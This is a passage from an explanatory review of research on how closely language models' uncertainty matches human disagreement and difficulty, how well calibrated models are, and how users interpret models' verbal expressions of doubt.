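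Sometimes the purpose of the labels determines what the probabilities should mean. Baan and colleagues draw on a distinction that Röttger and colleagues made in 2022, between datasets that describe the range of people's beliefs and datasets that prescribe a single one. Suppose a company writes a detailed rule about which comments to remove, and its moderators disagree about a comment. If the company wants to know whether the comment breaks the rule, it can treat the disagreement as a mistake by some of the moderators and measure calibration against an expert's ruling. If it wants to know how many readers the comment would offend, the disagreement is what it needs to measure. Treating everyone as applying the guidelines in the same way, as the reasoning models do, would suit the company in the first case and mislead it in the second.

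### Noise, and whose disagreement to match

Even on a contested question, some of the votes are mistakes. Nie and colleagues took unusual care to keep these out of ChaosNLI. Workers had to pass a test of five easy items and then a training round, and about one in ten of the items they labeled afterwards was a hidden check with a near-unanimous answer. On the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of workers failed the entry test, and the later checks blocked 14%. The remaining workers' accuracy on the near-unanimous items leveled off at around 92%, so a few stray votes in every hundred are normal even where nobody really disagrees. The seven people who marked it as certain that the woman with headphones was listening to music may have understood "definitely" differently or clicked the wrong button.

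Asking annotators to explain their labels, and then to judge those explanations, can help researchers separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset for which four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label. The same four then judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together. This is much more work than counting votes, which may be why the dataset is so small.

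Too few votes cause a different kind of noise. If 75% of a population would choose A, the share in a random sample of 100 people will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, but in a sample of five it will be off by about 19. Inoshita and Ueno had only three to five annotators per comment, and Ni and colleagues required only that each item have more than three. Part of the distance these studies measured between models and people must therefore be error in the human shares, and even a perfect predictor would have shown some distance. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so it gives much firmer evidence that the models themselves are wrong.

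Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem of hidden subgroups. Suppose 90% of younger readers find a comment offensive and 90% of older readers don't. If half the annotators are young and half are old, the vote is 50/50. A model that predicts 50% matches the overall vote but is 40 points off for each age group. The vote would also change if the researchers recruited a larger share of young people, even though the comment stayed the same. Baan and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that, for this reason, a single human distribution is a simplification.

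Real annotations can show the same pattern. In another dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four people rated how close two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which is not close to any of the four ratings.

Leonardelli and colleagues organised a competition with separate tasks for predicting the overall distribution of labels and predicting each annotator's labels. Some teams built the overall distribution from the individual predictions. For example, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model some of an annotator's earlier labels, had it predict that person's next ones, and added up the predictions for all the annotators. The resulting distributions were competitive with those of other methods.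 In principle, this lets a user choose which people to include, such as the readers of a particular website. But it requires earlier labels from each person, which most chatbot users don't have.

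## How human-like is the uncertainty of language models, and is it calibrated too?

On multiple-choice questions, small open-weight models tend to be unsure where people disagree, but the match is weak to moderate, and it almost disappears when models write their own answers. Many of the same models are also fairly well calibrated. Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies by Kyle Moore, Jesse Roberts and various co-authors, and some of their most striking numbers are less reliable than they seem.

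### Two studies of opinion polls

In March 2025, Moore and colleagues released a study that tested eight measures of language models' uncertainty against people's votes on 38 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They used opinion questions so that gaps in a model's knowledge could not distort the comparison, and left out personal experiences and topics on which views change quickly. They gave each question, with lettered options, to Llama and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and instructed each model to choose the answer it most agreed with.

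Three measures reached the study's threshold, a correlation of 0.3, in most models. One was the entropy of the ten most probable tokens. The other two were the probability of each option and how much that probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. The last two give a number for each option instead of each question, so they show whether a model can predict the votes rather than whether it is unsure on the same questions as people.

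Of the three, only the entropy result bears on human-likeness, and 38 questions are too few to establish it. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the study tried eight measures on every model. A formula combining five of the measures did better, with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it. But a sample this small could easily produce 0.5 if the true correlation were anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

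In a far larger follow-up in August 2025, Moore and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,998 questions drawn at random from the Roper Center's poll archive. In every model, nine entropy measures correlated at 0.5 or higher with disagreement among people, although the models' answers had little in common with people's. The correlation for the top probability, the simplest measure, did not consistently reach 0.3.

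Before calculating the share of people who gave each answer, the researchers removed replies such as "don't know/refused" and "not sure/skipped", because they wanted to study how models choose, not how often they decline to answer. This also removed many of the respondents who had said they were unsure, so the study compares models with the disagreement among people who picked an answer.

### Does the number of options explain the Roper result?

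The Roper questions varied in their number of options, with an average of 3.77. Maximum entropy rises with the number of options, from 1 bit for two options to 2 bits for four and 3.3 bits for ten. The study's formula does not divide entropy by this maximum, so a model could do well just by spreading its probability over however many answer letters a question has.

Suppose half the questions have two options and half have four. People's entropy averages 80% of the ceiling, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and so does the model's, but the two percentages are completely unrelated. The ceilings are 1 and 2 bits, with a mean of 1.5, a mean square of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. The correlation between the two entropies in bits is then

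(0.25 × 0.8²) / (2.5 × (0.8² + 0.15²) − (1.5 × 0.8)²) = 0.16 / 0.216 ≈ 0.74

The correlation is well above 0.5, even though the model contains no information about which questions divide people. Dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value reduces the correlation to zero.

Real polls are less tidy than this example, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the Roper result is real. Two other findings suggest that the inflation may be large. First, the match between the models' rankings of the options and people's was near random, which is consistent with a model spreading its probability over the answer letters mostly regardless of what they stand for. Second, when the researchers later used another set of opinion questions with varying numbers of options, and this time divided by the ceiling, the correlation was very weak. That set differed in other ways too, so this isn't proof.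 Separate correlations for questions with two, three and four options would settle the matter, but the study gives only one figure per model and measure, covering all the questions together.

People disagree more when they have more options, so a model whose uncertainty also grows with the number of options is human-like to that extent. However, a program that only counted the options would be human-like in the same way.

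### What the Roper study tested as calibration

Opinion questions have no right answers, so Moore and colleagues tested calibration separately on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They first correlated each measure of uncertainty with whether the model was right, one subject at a time. Choice entropy, which is calculated over only the answer labels, did best. In nearly every model and subject, the models were more often right when it was low, with mild to moderate correlations. By every measure except choice entropy, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B 0.1 was slightly more likely to be right when it was less sure.

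These correlations measure discrimination, so a model that is much too confident can still do well on them.

The second test compared how often a model chose each letter with how often that letter was correct. It checked whether the match differed between questions where the model was more certain and those where it was less certain. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but letter counts can match even if every answer is wrong. If the correct answers to four questions are A, B, C and D, and a model answers B, C, D and A, each letter appears once in both lists, so the test would find a perfect match.

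The study's results on MMLU are evidence that choice entropy helps find a model's errors. They don't show that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also come from different questions than the results on human-likeness.

### Thirty models on questions with right answers

The third study, from May 2026, measured both properties on the same questions. Moore and colleagues tested 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, made up of base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families. They used MMLU to measure calibration only, since it has no record of people's uncertainty, and three other datasets to measure human-likeness:

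- Coane has 421 general-knowledge questions, which two psychologists had put to older adults in both a four-option and an open-ended version.
- CamChoice has 504 four-option questions that test reading comprehension, each with a passage to read.
- ProtoQA has 8,724 questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach, with an average of five options and 89 respondents each.

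| Questions | Measure of people's uncertainty | Match with the models' uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Coane, four options | Entropy of the votes | Weak to moderate, the clearest of the five |
| Coane, four options | Response time | Present in some models only |
| Coane, open-ended | Response time | Almost none |
| CamChoice | Entropy of the votes | Present in some models only |
| ProtoQA | Entropy of the votes | Consistent but very weak |

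The clearest match was for Gemma 2 9B on Coane, where the best measure had a correlation of 0.32 with the entropy of people's votes. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in this entropy between questions. Every question in Coane and CamChoice has four options, so differences in the number of options cannot inflate these results.

For the open-ended questions, Moore and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty as an average over the whole reply, as an average over only the part containing the answer, and at the first token alone. Only Falcon 3 10B showed a significant correlation, and only with the whole-reply average. The researchers suspect that superfluous text after the answer caused this correlation.

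This result doesn't necessarily mean that a model's uncertainty stops being human-like when it has to write its own answer. The open-ended version could only be compared with people's response times, which weren't reliably connected with the models' uncertainty on the four-option version either. Either the open-ended format or the use of response times could explain the result. To tell which, researchers would need another measure of people's uncertainty on open-ended questions, such as how many different answers they give.

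### Are the same models calibrated?

On the four-option Coane questions, every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.1 or less with at least one of the study's 17 measures. But choosing the best measure on the same questions used to compute the ECE makes every model look better calibrated than it is, and a user would have to know in advance which measure to trust.

Most of the 17 measures are also entropies, and calculating their ECE treats one minus the entropy as a confidence, although it is not a probability of being right. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and is right on 70% of such questions. Its top probability is perfectly calibrated, but one minus its scaled entropy is only 0.32, which gives an ECE of 0.38.

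The result also depends on how many tokens the entropy covers, because the study divides it by the maximum for that number of tokens. If all other tokens have a probability of zero, the same four probabilities give very different values:

| Tokens covered | Maximum entropy | One minus the scaled entropy | ECE if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four answer labels | 2 bits | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| The 10 most probable | 3.3 bits | 0.59 | 0.11 |
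| The 100 most probable | 6.6 bits | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A vocabulary of 32,000 | 15.0 bits | 0.91 | 0.21 |

Computed over the whole vocabulary, "confidence" would be 0.87 even for a model that gave each of the four options a probability of 0.25. On an easy test where a model gets about nine in ten questions right, this measure would therefore have a low ECE almost regardless of what the model was unsure about.

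The probability of the chosen answer doesn't have this problem, since it is a natural estimate of the chance that the answer is right. By that measure, most of the models were well calibrated on Coane, which is better evidence of calibration than the best-of-17 result. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, which were very poorly calibrated. Calibration was somewhat worse on CamChoice and MMLU but still substantial, and it varied less between models and datasets than human-likeness did.

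The open-ended questions come closest to showing calibration without human-likeness. Several measures had a low ECE on these questions, particularly the average entropy of the most probable tokens, but almost none of them correlated with people's response times. The warning about entropy applies here too, so the low ECE is only moderate evidence that the models' uncertainty tracked their errors.

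### Why the comparison with people fails

The average error of 0.226 that Moore and colleagues calculated for people on the four-option questions cannot show that models are better calibrated, because it averages the gaps question by question and the models' ECE averages them over bins. For the nₘ questions in a bin, with accuracy aᵢ and confidence cᵢ on question i, the two are related by

|Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)| / nₘ ≤ Σ |aᵢ − cᵢ| / nₘ

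A binned error is never larger than the unbinned error on the same data, because the gap for a bin is never larger than the average gap for its questions. Suppose people are 70% confident on two questions, and 90% of them get one right but only 50% get the other right. The average gap is 0.20 when each question is measured separately, but zero when both are in one bin.

The question-by-question method would instead be unfair to the models. A model answers each question once, so its accuracy on that question is either 0 or 1. If it is perfectly calibrated at 70% confidence, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.3 on the 70% of questions it gets right and 0.7 on the rest, for an average of 0.42. The choice of method would therefore determine whether people or models appeared better calibrated.

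The researchers also used response times to calculate two more calibration errors for people, 0.210 for the four-option version and 0.445 for the open-ended one. There is no natural way to convert seconds into a probability of being right, so these figures depend on how the response times are rescaled. A fair test would ask people how confident they are in each answer, then bin their answers and the models' in the same way.

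### What instruction tuning changes

The 2026 study tested 15 models both before and after instruction tuning. On the four-option Coane questions, the tuned models were less human-like than their base versions by nearly every measure, and worse calibrated by many. The loss of calibration fits what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU, but it varied across models. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B 0.1, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were considerably worse calibrated than most of the others by every measure Moore and colleagues used.

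The loss of human-likeness may be harder to repair than the loss of calibration, because tuning must have changed which questions the models were more unsure about, not just how unsure they were overall. The study measured human-likeness with rank correlations, which would have stayed the same if tuning had only made the models surer of everything.

Tuning worsened calibration on the multiple-choice questions and made no consistent difference to accuracy. On open-ended questions, tuning improved calibration by some measures, but the tuned models were less accurate than the base models.

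Tuning also brought the models' answers slightly closer to people's in the Roper study. In all five pairs, the tuned version chose the most popular answer more often than the base version did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 36% to 43%. Tuning can evidently make a model's answers more human-like while making its uncertainty less so, although these two results come from different questions.

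Results for base models probably overstate how human-like chatbots are, because chatbots are instruction-tuned. The effect of instruction tuning could depend on the method used. The 15 models come from only four developers and were all released by the end of 2024, and companies have changed their training considerably since then.

### Looking inside the models

A model's output probabilities are the end of a long calculation. The text passes through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers called activations. Moore and colleagues tested whether these contain information about people's uncertainty that doesn't reach the output. They used a probe, which is a simple statistical model that tries to predict something from activations, in the following way:

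1. They gave the language model each four-option Coane question and recorded the activations of every layer at the last token, just before the answer.
2. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the activations that comes as close as possible to people's uncertainty on each question. They did this separately for the entropy of the votes, the average response time, and the average response time of those who answered correctly.
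3. They divided the questions into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and predicted people's uncertainty on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been the tenth once.
4. They correlated the predictions with people's actual uncertainty.

The activations of almost every model predicted people's uncertainty substantially better than its output did. In Gemma 2 9B, predictions from the best layer had a correlation of about 0.6 with the entropy of people's votes, compared with 0.32 for the best output measure.

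However, the comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers fitted its weights to people's uncertainty on hundreds of questions but did not fit the output measures. The figure of 0.6 is also the highest from any layer. A regression on several output measures together, like the one in the Pew study, would be a fairer comparison.

A successful probe shows that one can calculate people's uncertainty, to some extent, from the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model makes that calculation or uses the result. The activations have to represent a question's topic, which might predict a good deal of people's uncertainty by itself. If older adults often disagree about recent pop music and rarely about geography, a probe could do well just by detecting the topic, even if the model didn't represent difficulty. One way to check is to test how well a regression predicts people's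 uncertainty from the text alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will succeed, includes baselines of this kind, based on word frequencies and question length.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers would have to intervene. They could change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the output probabilities become more or less spread out. If nothing changed, the model would contain the information but not use it. Moore and colleagues suggest this kind of manipulation as a next step.

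They also found that probes predicted the entropy of people's votes better in later layers, but predicted response times about equally well in all layers. They take this as initial evidence that models resemble groups of people more than individuals. But the response times are group averages too, and they include reading time, which a probe could predict from the length and wording of the text. Early layers already represent both, which would produce the same flat pattern.

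### Do models represent what people find hard?

Other researchers have looked at difficulty, meaning how often people get a question wrong, which usually goes together with uncertainty on fair exam questions.

Probes trained on a language model's activations predict how difficult problems are for people well, and better than they predict how difficult problems are for language models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes read the activations from before the model began its answer. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model itself succeeded. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models of up to 72 billion parameters. The correlation reached 0.88 on competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on people, and 0.58 on school maths problems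 with ratings based on language models' attempts.

Noise could partly explain why models seem to hold better information about people's failures than about their own. Ratings based on many people are fairly stable, while a model's success on a maths problem can vary a lot from one attempt to the next, and no probe can predict that variation. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* raises this possibility, and its two figures also come from different sets of problems.

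Studies of output probabilities find a much weaker link to how difficult people find questions, closer to the results on Coane. In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) compared two measures of models' uncertainty with students' answers to 451 questions from a biopsychology course. The correlations were weak and varied substantially by question type. The models' uncertainty also behaved differently when they were right and when they were wrong, a difference that an average over all questions hides.

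A weak signal can still be useful alongside others. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) combined models' uncertainty with features of the text to predict how difficult questions would be for students, and found that including the uncertainty improved predictions on three sets of questions covering factual knowledge and reading comprehension. That may be enough for a teacher who wants to guess the difficulty of a new exam question, though helping to predict difficulty is a much lower standard than having the same doubts as the students.

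### Calibration in the latest models

The best-known calibration figures for leading commercial models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of 2,500 expert-level questions created by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The paper reported that leading models were both inaccurate and poorly calibrated on the test. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence as a percentage, so the figures measure the calibration of stated confidence, not of token probabilities.

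The test uses the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like ECE, it compares confidence and accuracy within bins, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight. On the same bins, it is always at least as large as ECE. If 60% of the answers fall in bins with a gap of 0.10 and the rest in bins with a gap of 0.05, the ECE is 0.080 and the RMS error is 0.084.

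According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, models at the test's launch were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model was right 55% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. Scale lists calibration errors of 20 to 57 points for the dozen most accurate models.

More accurate models have generally been better calibrated, but only loosely. Two models on the leaderboard are each right about 46% of the time, and one has an error of 20 points while the other has one of 51. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the names behind some slightly older results, from February 2026:

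| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

These errors are very large, but the way the questions were chosen makes them larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Scale Labs explains that a question could enter the test only if several leading models had answered it wrongly. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of its answers to a large pool of questions, it gets 80% of them right. On just the questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they are still likely to share some of the older models' mistakes.

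Errors in the answer key add to the problem. The encyclopedia article cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gave the right answer to such a question would count as overconfident. The figures show that high stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on very hard questions, but not how well calibrated the same models are on everyday ones.

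### Do the small-model results carry over?

The three studies by Moore and his co-authors conflict on whether model size affects how human-like a model's uncertainty is. In the Pew study, the entropy of the ten most probable tokens was less human-like in larger models. The Roper study found no apparent effect of size on its best measures, and the 2026 study found no consistent relationship between size and human-likeness. The Pew study had only 38 questions and the later studies had far more, so its trend may have been due to chance. The largest model in the three studies has 13 billion parameters, and the absence of a trend from 1 to 13 billion is weak evidence about models that are many times larger.

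Size may matter less than reasoning. The small models in these tests had to answer without reasoning, and the researchers measured their uncertainty from the first token. The strongest current models usually reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* finds that the difficulty of problems for humans and their difficulty for a model diverge as the model reasons more. This makes sense because reasoning lets a model solve problems that people still find hard. If the model's confidence tracks its own success, that confidence will stay calibrated but become less human-like.

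The Dutch word puzzles suggest how far this might go, since a calibrated GPT-5.6 Sol would be only a little less sure of its answers to the puzzles people find hardest than to the rest. So on questions of fact, the uncertainty of a well-calibrated frontier model is probably less human-like than that of small models, which is weakly to moderately human-like. This doesn't apply to opinion questions, where greater ability doesn't move a model's answers away from people's in the same way.

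Researchers could test this on a closed model without its token probabilities by asking it each of the 421 Coane questions a hundred times, which would take about 42,000 short replies, and using the spread of those replies as its uncertainty. A greater obstacle may be that the questions are too easy. If a frontier model answers nearly all of them correctly every time, it will have almost no uncertainty to compare with people's, and the test would need harder questions that many people have also answered.

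## Do people understand a model better when it expresses doubt as people do?

Making a model's doubts more like people's would be worthwhile if it helped users understand the model. The case that it would can be set out in three steps:

1. From talking to each other, people have learned to tell how sure a speaker is and what that says about the answer.
2. They carry these expectations over to language models.
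3. Therefore, if a model is unsure where people are unsure, and says so as people do, its users will read it correctly.

In the Pew study, Moore and colleagues imagine a model that calls itself "mostly certain" when its certainty is 60%. Users may take the phrase to mean about 90% and so trust the answer too much. They suggest that reporting a measure of uncertainty that matches people's could help people and AI work together. In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues add that similarity in how doubt "occurs and presents" may build rapport, because users could safely apply the expectations they have of other people. They also mention that people and models with different doubts could instead compensate for each other's weaknesses. Moore and colleagues offer these ideas as reasons to measure human-likeness, and did not test them on users in either study.

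### Which doubts, and which words

The argument conflates the claim that a model should be unsure about the same questions as people with the claim that it should use words of doubt as people do. A model could do either without the other. For example, it could be unsure about exactly the same questions as people but describe 60% confidence as "mostly certain".

The example of "mostly certain" supports only the claim about words. The model in it may be perfectly calibrated, and its only mistake is the phrase. It could instead say "60%" or use a phrase that people understand as about 60%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled 115 such phrases from earlier research in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. People put "reasonable to assume" at 0.605 and "I think" at 0.63, so either would convey roughly the right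 probability. Changing the phrase would not change which questions the model is unsure about.

Reporting a more human-like measure of uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem in the example, since that measure could still be too high or too low. The model would also have to put it into words.

Let h be the user's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, c the model's confidence, and a the model's actual accuracy on such questions. Then

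|h − a| ≤ |h − c| + |c − a|

The first term on the right is the user's error in interpreting the model's words, and the second is the model's miscalibration. If both are zero, the user's estimate is exactly right, whether or not the model expresses doubt about the same questions as people do.

The twenty-question quiz, where the model does worse on the ten questions that people find easier, shows the difference. Suppose users hear each phrase at its average value in Duan and colleagues' list, where "confident" is 0.90 and "very likely" is 0.853:

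| The model's doubts and words | First ten (60% right) | Second ten (90% right) | Users' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with well-chosen words | "reasonable to assume" | "confident" | 0.00 |
| Calibrated, with one badly chosen phrase | "very likely" | "confident" | 0.13 |
| Copied from people, with well-chosen words | "confident" | "reasonable to assume" | 0.30 |

The model that copies people's doubts meets every condition of the argument, yet its users make the worst estimates of its accuracy. They know how sure it claims to be, but this misleads them about whether its answers are right. The conclusion follows only if the model also fails on the questions where people are unsure.

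### Do people expect models to fail where people fail?

There is good evidence that people judge models partly as they would judge other people. An article from MIT, *Large language models don't behave like people*, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might assume the friend is also good at constructing sentences, even if you have never asked them about it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of people making this kind of inference about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. But the pairs that did change their minds were fairly predictable from the text, with an AUROC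 of 0.81 for the best predictor, so people seem to generalize in similar ways.

That shared way of generalizing often failed. People who saw Llama 2 correctly track the positions of players in a soccer puzzle became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a statistical model of people's beliefs to estimate how well those beliefs would match the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, and worst for users who required 99% confidence. The scores for the cautious users were all very close, at 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old. Still, the result shows that a more capable model isn't always easier to predict.

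*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) shows more directly that people apply human standards of difficulty to AI. In its lab experiments, people treated an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, although an AI that fails such a task need not be. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes another experiment, from 2024, in which people predicted performance on one task from performance on another. They did this well for humans but poorly for language models.

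However, people don't apply all their expectations of other people to AI unchanged. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

These findings support the second step of the argument, but they count against giving a model human-like doubts if its failures aren't human-like, because doubt is most informative where users don't expect it. A user who expects the quiz model to do well on the first ten questions is wrong. The model would confirm that mistake by sounding sure on those questions, whereas calibrated doubt would correct it.

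Unexpected doubt could also make people trust a model too little. If they take a failure on an easy question as a sign of general incompetence, they might react the same way to "I'm not sure" on one, and stop using a model that is right about nearly everything else. None of these experiments tested this, because they showed people a model's successes and failures, not its doubts. A direct test would separately vary when a model expresses doubt and how it words that doubt. Some users would see a model that expresses doubt where it tends to make errors, and others would see one that expresses doubt where people would. Within each group, half would see phrases of doubt used in the ordinary way and half would not. The researchers could then compare users' estimates of the model's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

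### How much doubt do users pick up?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its users. The study, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o for short trivia questions, and worked as follows:

1. The researchers read each model's confidence in its answer from its token probabilities. For the trivia questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to "true" when they asked whether its own answer was true or false.
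2. They had the model write an explanation of the answer.
3. They showed people the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

In the first experiment, 122 people judged 40 questions each, with explanations written in the models' normal style. For every model, people's estimates had a higher calibration error than the model's own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people thought the answers more reliable than they were. People were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones:

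| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Someone who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would have overestimated them here. This matters less for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of the estimates. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

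In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind gave only the phrase and the answer, in about nine words. The 179 participants gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when the phrase was more confident. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them find the errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the phrase alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

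The researchers then used the same responses to simulate a model whose words match its confidence. They kept a person's estimate only if the explanation sounded unsure when the model's confidence was low, somewhat sure when it was medium and sure when it was high. Compared with the normal explanations, this improved both the calibration and the discrimination of people's estimates for all three models. Because this was a simulation, nobody used a model that consistently worded its explanations this way, and people might have responded differently if they had.

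The procedure changed only the words the models used to express a given level of confidence. They were unsure about the same questions as before, so their doubts became no more like people's. The result therefore supports the claim that models should use words of doubt as people do, provided their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

Better estimates didn't help participants answer more accurately. After judging each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence didn't change this, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to come up with a better answer when they doubted the model's.

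Steyvers and colleagues offer two explanations for why models sound surer than their probabilities justify. Training on human preferences may reward long, convincing explanations. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The second explanation fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models were more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own.

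### What do a model's probability words tell people?

Steyvers and colleagues chose the phrases for the models, whereas Duan and colleagues let models pick from a list and tested whether the meanings people give those phrases predicted which answers were right. They replaced each phrase with its value from the human ratings and averaged the values if a reply contained several. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was about 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones.

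The researchers then developed a method called VOCAL, which learns a separate value for each phrase from the model's record. Suppose a reply contains N phrases with values c₁ to c_N, and let c̄ be their average. VOCAL chooses the values that minimize the average of

−z log c̄ − (1 − z) log(1 − c̄)

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Phrases that tend to accompany right answers therefore get high values. With these learned values, GPT-4o's AUROC on the maths problems rose to about 0.6. On a set of science questions, the learned values were often very different from the human ones:

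| Phrase | Human rating | Value learned for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| think | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The paper's comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely". The learned values are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are positions on a rescaled ranking, not probabilities. A few wrong answers could also push a rare phrase to the bottom. VOCAL is meant to correct for this by pulling similar phrases together, but it measures similarity by shared sequences of three units. If these are letters, "likely" counts as closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely".

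The order of the phrases is still informative, though less reliable than it looks in the table. A reader would trust "very likely" far more than "I think", but on these questions GPT-4o was apparently right more often when it said "I think". The learned values reflect how often the model's answers were correct, so they don't reveal what it "means" by a phrase, but a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs that record anyway.

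A program can use VOCAL's values directly, but a person who reads "very likely" will still understand it as about 85%. To help that person, a developer would have to use the table in reverse, working out how reliable an answer is and then printing a phrase that people understand to mean that level of reliability. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues did a crude version of this with three phrases.

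Even a phrase with the right average meaning will mislead some readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a model uses "possible" for a 42% chance, a reader who takes it to mean 17% will be off by 25 points, and one who takes it to mean 89% will be off by 47. The meaning also shifts with the subject. People understood "possible" as more likely when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Language models have a similar weakness. According to Duan and colleagues, Belém and colleagues found in 2024 that what a model has already learned biases the number it attaches to such a phrase. So the first step of the argument, that people have learned to read each other's doubt, is only roughly true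 of isolated phrases.

### How far should a model imitate people?

Ulmer and colleagues accept that words are imprecise but still argue that models should imitate some of the ways in which people communicate doubt. They call this "anthropomimetic uncertainty", from the Greek for "human" and the word "mimetic", or imitative. They give several reasons:

- People are likely to treat a chatbot as somewhat human because they talk to it. The aim is to reduce the harm this can do, not to make chatbots seem more human.
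- A vague phrase can be more honest than a number. "There is a 65% chance" sounds like the result of a calculation, while "probably" shows that the estimate is rough.
- Different people use phrases differently, but each person is usually consistent, which lets others learn what that person means.
- People adapt what they say to the listener. A model could likewise take account of how much a user knows and how much risk they accept.

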